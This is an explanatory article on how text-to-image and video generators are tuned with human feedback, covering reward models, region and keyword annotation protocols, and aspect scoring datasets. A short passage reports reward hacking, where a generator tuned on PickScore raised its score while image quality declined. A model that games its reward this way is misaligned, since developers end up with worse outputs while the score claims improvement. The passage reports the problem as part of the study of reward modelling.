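# Region-level and multi-aspect human feedback for text-to-image and video generation

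## How generators are tuned on human judgments

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A text-to-video generator produces a short clip. Developers train such a network in two stages. In pre-training, it is meant to learn as much as possible about what the world looks like from a huge, loosely curated collection of captioned images or videos. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much shorter stage, post-training, in which developers narrow the output towards pictures that people want. Nobody can write "what people want" as a formula, so developers collect human judgments of generated pictures and train on those.

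The human judgment used to tune a generator is usually a choice between two outputs or one grade for a single output. Rich feedback is more detailed human feedback on one output, with marked regions, marked words of the prompt, or separate scores for several qualities. To see why the extra detail is worth collecting, one needs to know how a generator builds an image and how a human choice becomes a training signal.

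### From noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. In both, a network learns to remove noise from pictures, and generation starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) shows that, under common settings, sampling from one is the same as sampling from the other, though flow matching has simpler arithmetic.

Training takes a clean image x and a noise image ε of the same size, and blends them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

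x(t) = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

The blend is the clean image x at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. It changes with t at the constant rate ε − x, called the velocity. The network receives the blend, t and the prompt, and the training loss is the squared difference between its output and the true velocity. For example, a pixel with clean value 0.8 and noise value −0.4 has a velocity of −1.2, and its blended value at t = 0.5 is 0.2. Going back from t = 0.5 to t = 0 changes the pixel by −0.5 × −1.2 = 0.6, which restores 0.8.

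A real network cannot recover the picture in one jump, because many clean pictures are compatible with the same noisy one. Its output points towards their average, and early in the process that average is a blur. The sampler therefore takes a small step, applies the network again to the slightly cleaner image, and repeats:

next image = current image + (next t − current t) · predicted velocity

McAllister and colleagues take 40 such steps in their experiments and call the sequence of images a sampling trajectory. Coarse layout settles early and fine detail late. This version is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so one starting point leads to different variants. Several reinforcement-learning methods depend on comparing these variants.

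Many generators add and remove noise on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that diffusion in pixel space uses much of its computation on detail that viewers barely perceive. They first trained an encoder that turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. Diffusion then runs on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid, and each grid location corresponds roughly to an 8 × 8 patch of pixels. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which lets every location draw on the encoded words. The latent's most important property for region-level feedback is that it keeps the two-dimensional layout of the picture, so a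 researcher can shrink a mark over a deformed hand to the grid and know which latent locations it covers. Some recent generators, including those in *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026), run directly on pixels instead.

A video model adds time to the same scheme. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes as dominant a design in which the encoder compresses time as well as height and width, so one latent location represents a small patch over several frames. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, then denoises all these locations together, using position codes that record where and when each belongs. The compression makes long clips practical to generate, but it also makes fine timing hard to adjust during later tuning. People also have more to judge in a video than in an image, because a clip with attractive frames can still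 flicker, change a character's face halfway through, or show one object passing through another.

### From human choices to a reward

People find it easier to compare two pictures than to grade one consistently, and a generator needs feedback on far more pictures than people can look at. A reward model addresses both problems. It is a network trained on human judgments that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number r, higher for images people would prefer. The standard way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers image A to image B, for the same prompt, at

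P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The correction to the two scores is almost three times as strong in the second case. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict people's choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the scores of all images for one prompt would not change the loss. Scores can therefore rank images for the same prompt, but they are not guaranteed to be comparable across prompts.

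Researchers first collected human choices between images from places where people were already making them. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) extracted 25,205 choices, covering 98,807 images, from the chat history of a Discord channel where a bot answered each prompt with several images and the user sent one back for refinement. They used these choices to fine-tune CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors so that a picture lies close to its caption. Their Human Preference Score (HPS) is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's. On 5,000 held-out choices, it matched the user's pick 43.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for unmodified CLIP, 26.1% for guessing and 42.0% for human participants. They also used the score to tune the generator Stable Diffusion, in one of the earliest projects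 to go from collecting human choices to changing a model with them.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application to collect users' preferences between generated images. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and this repeated until the user changed the prompt. The version of the dataset used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. PickScore, the reward model they trained on it, is a fine-tuned CLIP. Its loss amounts to Bradley-Terry for two images, with a target of one half for each image in a tie. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, while guessing would score 56.8% and human experts scored 68.0%. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had been hoping for, so the result means less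 than the paper's term "superhuman" suggests. When PickScore selected one image out of a hundred, raters preferred its selection to an ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

Later efforts mostly scaled this up. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) uses 798,090 human choices over 433,760 image pairs. *HPSv3* (2025) replaced CLIP with a much larger vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and beat PickScore by 17.2 percentage points on HPSv3's own test set. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the outputs of competing models. No amount of scaling can make accuracy perfect, because people disagree. Annotators for the reward model *ImageReward* (2023), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, agreed with one another on about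 65% of pairs.

### Two images with the same score

All these models return a scalar reward, which is a single number for the whole image. In a hypothetical example, the prompt asks for a woman holding three red tulips. Image A has beautiful lighting and correct anatomy, but the tulips are yellow. Image B has three red tulips, but the woman's left hand has six fingers.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
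| Single score (1–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Plausibility | 5 | 3 |
| Aesthetics | 5 | 4 |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 2 | 5 |
| Marked region | the flowers | the left hand |
| Marked word | "red" | none |

When images A and B both score 4, Bradley-Terry predicts an even split, which may well be how people would vote. But the score is nearly useless for improving the images, because A needs its flowers recolored and B needs its hand redrawn. A training method that receives only the score can make the whole image more or less likely, including its flawless background. It cannot work out which parts of the image raised or lowered the reward, a task called spatial credit assignment.

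Measurements on real images support this. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had annotators grade images from Pick-a-Pic on separate qualities and compared the grades with PickScore. The correlation was 0.35 with faithfulness, 0.13 with aesthetics and 0.01 with plausibility. Some of the weakness may come from comparing scores across prompts, since Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that such scores are comparable. The exact correlations are therefore less reliable than the finding that PickScore has almost no link to plausibility. The data likely explain that finding. Liang and colleagues found only about 10% of the dataset's images free of artifacts, the visible flaws that make part of a picture implausible. If that rate holds throughout, both images were flawed in at least four pairs out of five, and a vote for one of them gives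 little information about which flaw mattered.

How well such scores track faithfulness is more contested. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favored the more attractive image over the more faithful one, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) argues that it follows aesthetic appeal far more than fine-grained fidelity to the prompt. These findings appear to conflict with the correlations above, which were higher for faithfulness than for aesthetics, but both are probably right, because PickScore seems to register the gist of a prompt and miss the details. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave reward models one image with two prompts, one correct and one subtly wrong, so that the image's beauty could not influence the answer. PickScore scored 81.6% when the wrong prompt merely added something absent from the image,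 but only 50.6% on a test of spatial position and 52.8% on one of the counting tests, where chance is 50%.

More votes of the same kind do not clearly help. HPSv3 was trained on over a million pairs, but it scored 66.9% on a test of how objects and attributes combine, while the vision-language model it started from scored 83.4%. Training on preferences had weakened its ability to check a picture against its prompt. Su and colleagues attribute this to the pairs, because the two images usually differ in style, flaws and content at once, and a model can predict most votes from style alone. Annotators do weigh faithfulness to the prompt, but their votes don't record that they did. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) shows pairs of high-quality images in which annotators favored the one that followed the prompt, such as an image with two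 portals over an image with one. Its examples are hand-picked, but the point is plausible.

The omission does more harm once a generator is trained to raise the score. Ban and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, and separately on their own Arena reward model alone. Both times the reward kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. The symptoms they list include unrequested garbled text and photorealism in pictures meant to be cartoons. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) reports a milder case. Tuning an earlier FLUX model on PickScore sharpened textures, but a prompt for a resort's website still produced nothing that looked like a website. A different training algorithm with the same reward did produce one, so the score alone does not explain the failure.

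### What rich feedback adds

Rich feedback, as collected by Liang and colleagues in their dataset RichHF-18K, adds three kinds of annotation to the single score. Annotators mark regions of the image that contain an artifact or a misalignment, meaning a mismatch with the prompt. They also mark misaligned keywords, the prompt words that the image omits or shows incorrectly. Finally, they give aspect scores, which are separate ratings for qualities such as plausibility, aesthetics and faithfulness. In the tulip example, these annotations are in the lower rows of the table and immediately distinguish the two images.

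Developers can apply either kind of feedback, plain or rich, to a generator in several ways. In data filtering, they keep the images that score well and continue ordinary training on them. Guided sampling nudges each denoising step in the direction that raises the predicted score, without changing the network's weights. Reward backpropagation passes the gradient of the score back through the image to the generator's weights, which is possible because the reward model is a differentiable network. Preference optimization trains the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning samples several outputs, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely, which works even when the score has no usable gradient.

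All approaches follow the same steps. First, people annotate a sample of outputs. Researchers then train a feedback predictor, a reward model that also predicts regions, keywords or several aspect scores, because the generator will produce far more images than people can annotate. Developers use the predictions to repair individual outputs or to tune the generator. Finally, they check whether the outputs have improved. The predictor's own score is poor evidence of improvement, since tuning can raise it without improving the images.

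## Marking flawed regions and mismatched words

Liang and colleagues say that most human feedback on generated images has stayed simple partly because correcting a flawed image takes editing skill and a lot of time. For RichHF-18K, they wanted annotators to be able to identify flaws and their locations with a few clicks. This requires rules for what counts as a flaw, how much of the image one click covers, and what to do when annotators click in different places. Later teams chose different rules, which partly explains why their estimates of how often generators fail differ.

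### The RichHF-18K protocol

The images come from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset generated mostly by Stable Diffusion variants. Its users asked mainly for people, dogs and cats, so a random sample would have overrepresented those subjects. Liang and colleagues used PaLI, a visual question-answering model, to label each image as photorealistic or not and to assign it to one of five categories: human, animal, object, indoor scene or outdoor scene. They used these labels to select about 17,000 images, mostly photorealistic and roughly balanced across the categories. They excluded prompts that had fewer than 3 or more than 20 words, were not in English, or contained emoji. They randomly split the selected images into 16,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and took another 1,000 for testing from Pick-a-Pic's own test set.

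Three annotators from a trained group of 27 worked on each image. Each annotator examined the image, read the prompt, and clicked on every spot that contained an artifact, using a second color for spots that contradicted the prompt. Each click stood for a disc with a radius of 1/20 of the image height. The annotators knew this, so they could cover a deformed arm with a short row of clicks. They then clicked the keywords in the prompt that the image did not match. Finally, they scored the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, faithfulness, aesthetics and overall quality. They did all of this on one screen, because Liang and colleagues wanted the scores to reflect the flaws that the annotator had just marked.

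The list of artifacts was broad. It included distorted, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects, garbled text, scenes that make no sense, and excessive blur. Except for blur, these did not count as artifacts if the prompt had asked for them. Mismatches with the prompt had a rule for each kind:

| Mismatch | Click in the prompt | Click on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Person, animal or object missing | the missing thing | nothing |
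| Wrong attribute, such as color | the attribute | the object |
| Wrong action | the action | where the wrong action appears |
| Wrong number | the number | nothing |
| Wrong position | the position word | nothing |
| Anything else | the word concerned | nothing |

An annotator who follows these rules marks a missing dog or a wrong count only in the prompt, not on the image, so an image can have no misalignment marks and still not match its prompt. In the test set, 144 of 995 images have no such marks, and some of them may well show the wrong number of objects. Anyone who uses the marked regions without the keywords will miss these errors.

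The annotation took about 3,000 hours of work. Spread over three passes through 18,000 images, that is 3 minutes and 20 seconds per pass.

### From three annotators to one label

Three annotators rarely click on the same pixel, so Liang and colleagues averaged their marks. They drew each annotator's discs on a separate map, with 1 inside a disc and 0 outside, and took the mean of the three maps. The result is a heatmap whose value at each location is the fraction of annotators whose discs marked it as flawed.

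Suppose the woman with three red tulips and a six-fingered hand, from the earlier example, appears in a 512 × 512 image. Each click becomes a disc with a radius of 25.6 pixels, covering about 2,060 pixels, or 0.8% of the image. Two annotators click on the hand, 20 pixels apart, and the third misses it. The two discs share about half their area. The heatmap's value is 2/3 where they overlap, 1/3 in the rest of each disc and 0 everywhere else. For the scores, Liang and colleagues took the mean and rescaled it to the range 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. If the three annotators rate the image's aesthetics at 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4.33 and the rescaled score is 0.83.

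A majority vote decided which keywords counted as misaligned. In that example's other image, which has yellow tulips, "red" counts as misaligned if at least two of the three annotators clicked it. If only one of them also clicked "holding", that click is discarded. A single click on the image, however, stays in the heatmap with the value 1/3. A low heatmap value can therefore come from a doubtful flaw or from an obvious one that two annotators overlooked.

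Liang and colleagues measured agreement on the scores by the gap between the highest and lowest of the three. All three annotators agreed exactly on about 25% of the images and were within one point of each other on about 85%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because three people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 23% of the time, and more often if most scores lay near the middle of the scale, as they do here. If 40% of all scores were 3s, 25% were 4s, 20% were 2s, 10% were 5s and 5% were 1s, chance alone would produce 46%. The annotators clearly did better than that, but one point is a quarter of the whole scale. These percentages also don't measure how well the clicks agreed.

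The figure of about 10% of images without artifacts should also be interpreted with care. In the test set the share is 7%, or 69 of 995 images, and an image counts only if none of the three annotators clicked on it. Liang and colleagues noticed that their annotators marked more faces and hands than necessary. Flaws are more common there, but people also look there first. The researchers reduced the problem by frequently reminding annotators to be less strict, and consider it minor in the finished dataset.

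### Points, boxes and masks

Liang and colleagues chose points over bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn tightly around a flaw, because they found points much faster to place and because a few discs around the points can follow an irregular shape. A mask is more exact because the annotator paints over the flawed pixels.

The earliest work marked flaws with masks. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied models that fill a hole in a photograph, for instance after a user removes a passer-by. A trained team examined 4,795 filled images and painted over any bad parts. The researchers hid the original photograph and the outline of the hole so the team would judge only how the picture looked. Team members checked one another's work, then one expert reviewed all of it, and these checks changed about 10% of the labels. The team found nothing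 worth marking on 832 images.

The researchers then asked three more people, all with a background in photography or design, to mark the 479 test images. They compared the new masks with the team's by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical masks have an IoU of 1. The three people scored 0.46, 0.42 and 0.37, and the highest scorer had done this work before. About 75% of the area this person marked was inside the team's masks, but this person's masks covered only 54% of the area the team had marked. This suggests that an experienced annotator mostly agrees with colleagues about the worst part of a flaw but much less about where it ends.

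Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, extended the method to 10,168 images from ten image-generation tasks, including text-to-image. Experts took about a minute to mark each image, or about 170 hours in total. The averaged masks show that flaws in generated portraits lie mostly around and below the chin, where the generator renders microphones, necklaces and collars. In full-length figures, flaws cluster at the head, neck, hands and feet.

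The largest collection, Achilles-600K, marks defects with boxes. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built it in *Diagnose-to-Generate* from the output of four recent generators, including Qwen-Image and Nano Banana Pro. Annotators drew a tight box around each structural defect and chose one of four categories: human anatomy, animal anatomy, object shape, or interactions, such as two things passing through each other. Two of the twenty annotators labeled each image independently, and an expert settled their disagreements. Before the expert stepped in, the boxes had a mean IoU of 0.79. Agreement on the categories was 0.82 by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

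Annotators agree more closely on boxes (an IoU of 0.79) than on masks (at most 0.46), but the comparison is unfair to masks. A badly filled hole often has smeared edges, while a hand has a clear outline. The box figure is also an average over pairs of boxes, and a defect that only one annotator noticed has no pair. If the average leaves such defects out, it measures how similarly two people frame the same flaw, not whether they find the same flaws. The boxes are also small, at least in the test images that Li and colleagues prepared, where the median area is about 1,224 pixels, roughly a 35 × 35 square. Two such squares have an IoU of 0.79 when one sits 4 pixels to the side of the other, so annotators agree very well on how to frame a flaw.

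Discs are far coarser than boxes. On an image 1,024 pixels high, a RichHF-18K disc would cover about 8,200 pixels, nearly seven times the area of the median box, so one click can mark the left hand as wrong but can hardly pinpoint the finger.

The published working times don't show that painting masks is slow. Painting a mask took about one minute, and annotating a RichHF-18K image took more than three. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the RichHF-18K annotators marked two kinds of points, picked out keywords, and gave four scores, while the mask painters were experts with a single task. Achilles-600K's twenty annotators made two passes over 600,000 images, an average of 60,000 inspections each, so each inspection must have been short.

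Boxes seem to offer the best trade-off between precision and annotation effort for tuning a generator. Shrinking a mask to the latent grid removes much of its extra precision, since a 35-pixel box is only four or five locations wide there. Boxes also separate individual defects and can each be labeled with a category, unlike an averaged heatmap. They work less well for long, slanted shapes, because even a tight box around a badly drawn arm may contain mostly background.

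Rapidata, a company that collects judgments from large numbers of people, also had people mark points on images, but it did not use a small trained team. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes the resulting 1.5 million annotations of 13,000 images by 152,684 people. At least 20 people rated each image for style, coherence (roughly what Liang and colleagues call plausibility) and match with the prompt. If an image scored badly on coherence or match, additional people marked up to three points on it. Each point became a spot that fades with distance, with a standard deviation of 5% of the image's shorter side. Rapidata gave more weight to people who had done well on earlier tasks.

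With a crowd this large, Rapidata did not need majority votes. It kept a weighted count for every word in the prompt, which is low for a slightly inaccurate word and high for a plainly wrong one. Because some clicks are careless, even words that match the image can have counts above zero. For the prompt "a fluffy pillow and a leather belt", the word "pillow" has a count of about 5.5, but "and", which cannot be depicted wrongly, still has about 1. Mapping only low-scoring images can also miss flaws. The cutoff for coherence was 3.8 out of 5, and an attractive picture with one bad finger may well score higher and so have no map.

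### Mismatches with no place to mark

One of Rapidata's prompts is for three cats and one dog on the grass, but the image shows two cats and two dogs. People couldn't click on the missing cat, and Kuhlmann-Joergensen reports that most clicked on the dog in the foreground. A model trained on that map would learn that a dog is out of place even though the prompt includes one. The RichHF-18K rules avoid this by having annotators mark the word "three" or "cats" in the prompt and leave the image unmarked. Even so, Liang and colleagues report that their annotators found absent objects hard to label, and they suspect that such cases made the misalignment heatmaps noisy.

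A second example from Rapidata fails for a different reason. The prompt asks for a brown toilet with a white wooden seat, but the colors are wrong on the whole object, and three points cannot cover that area. Kuhlmann-Joergensen suggests letting people draw freely, which would effectively bring back masks.

Marking keywords works well for absent objects but less well for other errors. An object that nobody requested occupies a region of the image, but no word in the prompt corresponds to it. Marking "red" as mismatched doesn't record whether the tulips came out yellow or blue. Some words also describe things a viewer can't check. In one RichHF-18K example, the prompt asks for a fat orange cat with lasagna in its mouth, "shot on Leica M6". The final labels mark "fat", "lasagna", "Leica" and "M6" as misaligned, although few people could tell from a picture which camera would have taken it.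 Keywords and regions are most useful together, because the keyword identifies the request that failed and the region shows where.

### What counts as a flaw

A human hand should have five fingers, but a dragon's wing has no correct number of joints. Datasets treat such cases in incompatible ways. In RichHF-18K, an oddity doesn't count as a flaw if the prompt requested it. Rapidata asked people to judge coherence without showing them the prompt, so a six-fingered alien may be rated lower even if the user wanted six fingers. Li and colleagues removed fictional anatomy from the 10,000 examples they used to teach a model to explain defects, along with images too dark, blurred or obstructed to inspect. This kept ambiguous examples out of the training material, but they concede that the excluded kinds of image remain difficult for their model.

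Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, wrote the most lenient rules, for a dataset without marked regions. Annotators sorted 343,269 generated images into normal and flawed ones and gave each flawed image one or more defect types, such as a deformed hand or objects that overlap impossibly. Wang and colleagues object that the points in RichHF-18K do not distinguish one type of defect from another. Their own labels give the type of defect but not its location, so the label "deformed hand" gives a training method no information about which hand is deformed. Fewer than 2,000 of the images have written descriptions of where each defect is.

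Under these rules, a defect counts only if an annotator can spot it within three seconds. Anything with a reasonable explanation is allowed, as is any imaginable special case, such as a dragon. Annotators ignored errors in written text and treated an artificial look as a matter of style. They normally marked only the two most obvious problems in an image, so individual defects are undercounted. Of the flawed images, 62% have a problem with human anatomy, and 32% have deformed hands.

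By MagicMirror's standards, 51% of its images are normal, compared with 7% to 10% in RichHF-18K. Part of the gap is real progress, since MagicMirror includes newer generators. Its annotators found defects in 60.4% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 but in only 37.0% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a model from 2024. The labeling rules must explain much of the rest. RichHF-18K treats blur and garbled text as artifacts, and an image counts as flawed if even one of its three annotators clicks on it once. Nobody has labeled the same images under both sets of rules, so the two causes cannot be separated, and rates from different datasets cannot be compared.

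### How often untuned generators get the structure right

Li and colleagues also prepared a test for generators, which is part of their Achilles-Benchmark. It has 800 prompts about people, animals, interactions and complex objects. The prompts require the difficult part, such as the hands, to stay visible, because a generator could otherwise do well by putting every hand in a pocket. An automatic check first confirms that the requested subject is present. A model trained on Achilles-600K then looks for structural defects. The score is the percentage of outputs that pass both steps:

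score = 100 × (outputs with the subject visible and no defect) / (all outputs)

If 40 of 800 outputs lack the subject and 270 of the other 760 have a defect, 490 of the 800 are good and the score is 61.25. Dividing by 760 instead would give 64.5, and would favor a generator that omits subjects it cannot draw properly. The score does not measure beauty, or faithfulness to the prompt beyond whether the subject is present.

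These are the published results for generators without any tuning against defects:

| Generator | People | Animals | Objects | Interactions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1 | 45.00 | 49.00 | 91.41 | 81.54 | 63.08 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 46.00 | 44.50 | 89.60 | 84.71 | 62.16 |
| HunyuanVideo | 43.20 | 48.50 | 88.50 | 86.15 | 62.15 |
| Bagel | 41.00 | 48.00 | 87.92 | 85.96 | 60.53 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 41.00 | 43.00 | 90.56 | 78.37 | 59.54 |

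About 60% of outputs have no structural defects. Objects are generated correctly about 90% of the time, but more than half of the pictures of people and animals have defects.

The origin of these numbers is doubtful. Wang and colleagues published a similar test, MagicBench, in September 2025, with its own 800 prompts and its own detector. Their results for GPT-image-1, FLUX.1-dev and Bagel match those in the table to the second decimal in every column. The row for Seedance 1.0 Pro, a video generator, appears there under the name Seedream 3.0, an image generator. New images judged by a new detector would not reproduce old scores so exactly, so Li and colleagues, who work at the same company, probably copied these rows. If so, the figures describe generators from 2025 or earlier, scored by the older detector. On its own test images, that detector found 64% of the flawed ones, and 78% of the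 images it flagged were flawed. At those rates it flags about 82 images for every 100 that are flawed, so the true share of sound images is probably below 60%. The origin also matters for any claim of improvement, because a tuned generator's score has to be compared with a starting score from the same detector.

Li and colleagues report one check that does not depend on either detector. HumanRefiner, a stricter evaluator specializing in abnormal human figures, classified 42.2% of FLUX.1-dev's outputs as free of anomalies, close to the 46% in the table for pictures of people.

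## Rating images on separate aspects

A structurally sound image can still look drab or show the wrong thing, and annotators often can't trace these failings to one spot. Aspect scores record them, but are worth collecting only if the aspects are different qualities and raters can judge each one independently.

### Three qualities that come apart

An image can do well on any two of plausibility, aesthetics and faithfulness and badly on the third, as these hypothetical cases show:

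| Prompt | Image | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whale reading a book in an underwater library | An elegant painting of the scene, but the whale has two tails | Low | High | High |
| A deliberately ugly, badly lit snapshot of a kitchen | A dim, greenish, cluttered kitchen | High | Low | High |
| A slice of pizza on a plate | A beautiful photograph of a bowl of noodles | High | High | Low |

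An image can be plausible without being realistic. If a prompt asks for a whale that is reading and the image shows it with two tails, only the second tail is a mistake, because the prompt asked for the reading. In their instructions to ImageReward annotators, Xu and colleagues used the example of a unicorn, which should have one horn even though unicorns don't exist. They also listed people eating noodles with their hands as an error, although that is only unusual.

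If the scores are added up, a generator loses points for following a prompt that asks for an ugly kitchen. Reward models already have this problem. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, cite earlier work in which such models gave lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions.

An image can show everything a prompt names and still be unfaithful to it. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) deals with figures of speech that a generator takes literally. For example, if a prompt describes a boxer as a bull in the ring and the image shows a boxer with an actual bull, the generator has misread the request.

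Some datasets don't fully separate these qualities. ImageReward's fidelity scale mixes plausibility with aesthetics, because its top rating is for images that are both free of errors and beautiful. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) adapted the same instructions and made aesthetic quality a separate item. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts clarity under aesthetics and overall blur under detail quality. A blurred image therefore scores lower on both, so the two scores will correlate even if raters are careful.

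### Three ways to ask

Researchers have collected aspect judgments as ratings, as choices between two images, and as answers to a checklist. The main examples are, respectively, ImageReward, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) of Zhang and colleagues, and the checklist in *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

| | ImageReward | MPS | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Ratings from 1 to 7, then a ranking | A choice per aspect, derived from ratings | Yes/no checklist |
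| Aspects | Alignment, fidelity, overall | Aesthetics, detail quality, alignment, overall | 5 for images, split into 18 finer ones |
| Images | 4 to 9 for each of 8,878 prompts | 607,541 | 48,000, plus 33,000 videos |
| Annotators | One per prompt, plus an inspector | Three per pair, 170 in total | Trained staff of a specialist company |
| Reported agreement | 65.3% on the better image | None | 89.3% on yes/no answers |

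ImageReward's annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt (faithfulness), fidelity and overall quality. The instructions described the ends of each scale, and sometimes the middle. For instance, a fidelity rating of 4 means an obvious mistake that doesn't spoil the picture, such as a car whose tires are detached from its body. Annotators also ticked boxes for specific problems, and found faulty bodies in about 21% of images, averaged over the prompt categories. They then ranked all the images for each prompt, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted their ratings.

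ImageReward learned only from the rankings and returns a single number, so the aspect ratings influenced it only by shaping how annotators ranked. It picked the better image in 65.1% of test pairs, versus 62.8% for PickScore and 54.8% for unmodified CLIP. The test prompts came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers. This probably helped ImageReward most, because it had learned from the same annotation scheme.

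For MPS, annotators saw two images for the same prompt and rated both from 1 to 5 on every aspect. Zhang and colleagues then converted the ratings into choices. The higher-rated image wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. This removes differences between strict and lenient raters but discards the size of the gap, since ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same label as ratings of 4 and 3. The dataset has 918,315 pairs, and each of the 170 annotators judged about 16,000 on average. Inspectors checked a fifth of the work, but Zhang and colleagues report no agreement rate.

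MPS is a version of CLIP that scores an image on whichever aspect the user selects. Each aspect has a list of words, such as "light" and "color" for aesthetics or "quantity" and "position" for alignment. The model compares this list with the prompt and hides the prompt words that have little to do with it. For "three red tulips", it should ideally attend to "three" when it scores alignment and to "red" when it scores aesthetics. These are the percentages of human choices that several models predicted correctly on the MPS test set:

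| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

MPS has a large advantage only on detail quality, which includes distorted faces and hands. On aesthetics and alignment, it beats an older specialist model by about one percentage point. The word lists account for most of the gain on detail quality. Without them, the same network scored 58.8%, and a separate network trained for each aspect reached 76.8%. On overall preference, MPS gained little outside its own dataset. It scored 67.5% on ImageReward's test set, compared with 65.1% for ImageReward, and 83.5% on HPSv2's test set, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2.

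VisionReward breaks each aspect into a checklist of small questions. Annotators chose from a graded list of options, such as very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry or completely blurry. Xu and colleagues turned these five options into four yes/no questions: whether the image is very clear, at least clear, not blurry, and not completely blurry. This converts about 17 choices per image into 59 answers, so the 3 million answers for images represent roughly 800,000 judgments.

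This conversion also inflates the 89.3% agreement rate. If one annotator picks "clear" and another picks "very clear", they disagree about the image but agree on three of the four answers. Two people who picked among the five options at random would agree on 60% of the answers. The rate isn't comparable with ImageReward's 65.3%, which measures agreement on which of two images is better, where chance agreement is 50%.

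### From checklist answers to a preference

VisionReward needs a rule for combining the answers into a score. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions and gave each question a weight:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. All questions are worded so that yes should be the better answer. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which image people chose in 44,000 pairs. This amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with R as the reward. Suppose image A has a prominent subject (weight 0.131) and isn't monotonous (0.211), while image B fails on both but has perfect hands (0.072), which A lacks. If all other answers match, A's reward is 0.27 higher, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 57%.

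Learning the weights requires people to compare few images, while the checklist takes more human work. On the HPSv2 test set, the weights reached 77.6% accuracy with 200 training pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, after which more pairs did not help.

The question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes has a weight of 2.354, more than all other questions combined. The question about perfect hands has a weight of 0.072, and the one about a beautiful face has a weight of 0. For several reasons, these weights are poor measures of how much people care about each aspect.

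- Many answers overlap. Avoiding blur correlates with human preference at 0.284, almost as strongly as matching the prompt (0.297), but its weight is only 0.065 because other questions carry much of the same information.
- Overlap also produced negative weights, which would have penalized good answers. Xu and colleagues set these to zero and repeated the fit. Of the 60 questions listed for images, 27 ended with a weight of zero.
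- The model answers some questions badly. On test images, it was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were essentially correct, and 38% of the time about whether they avoided obvious errors. A coin would do better. The low weights for hands may therefore reflect what the model can see more than what people want.

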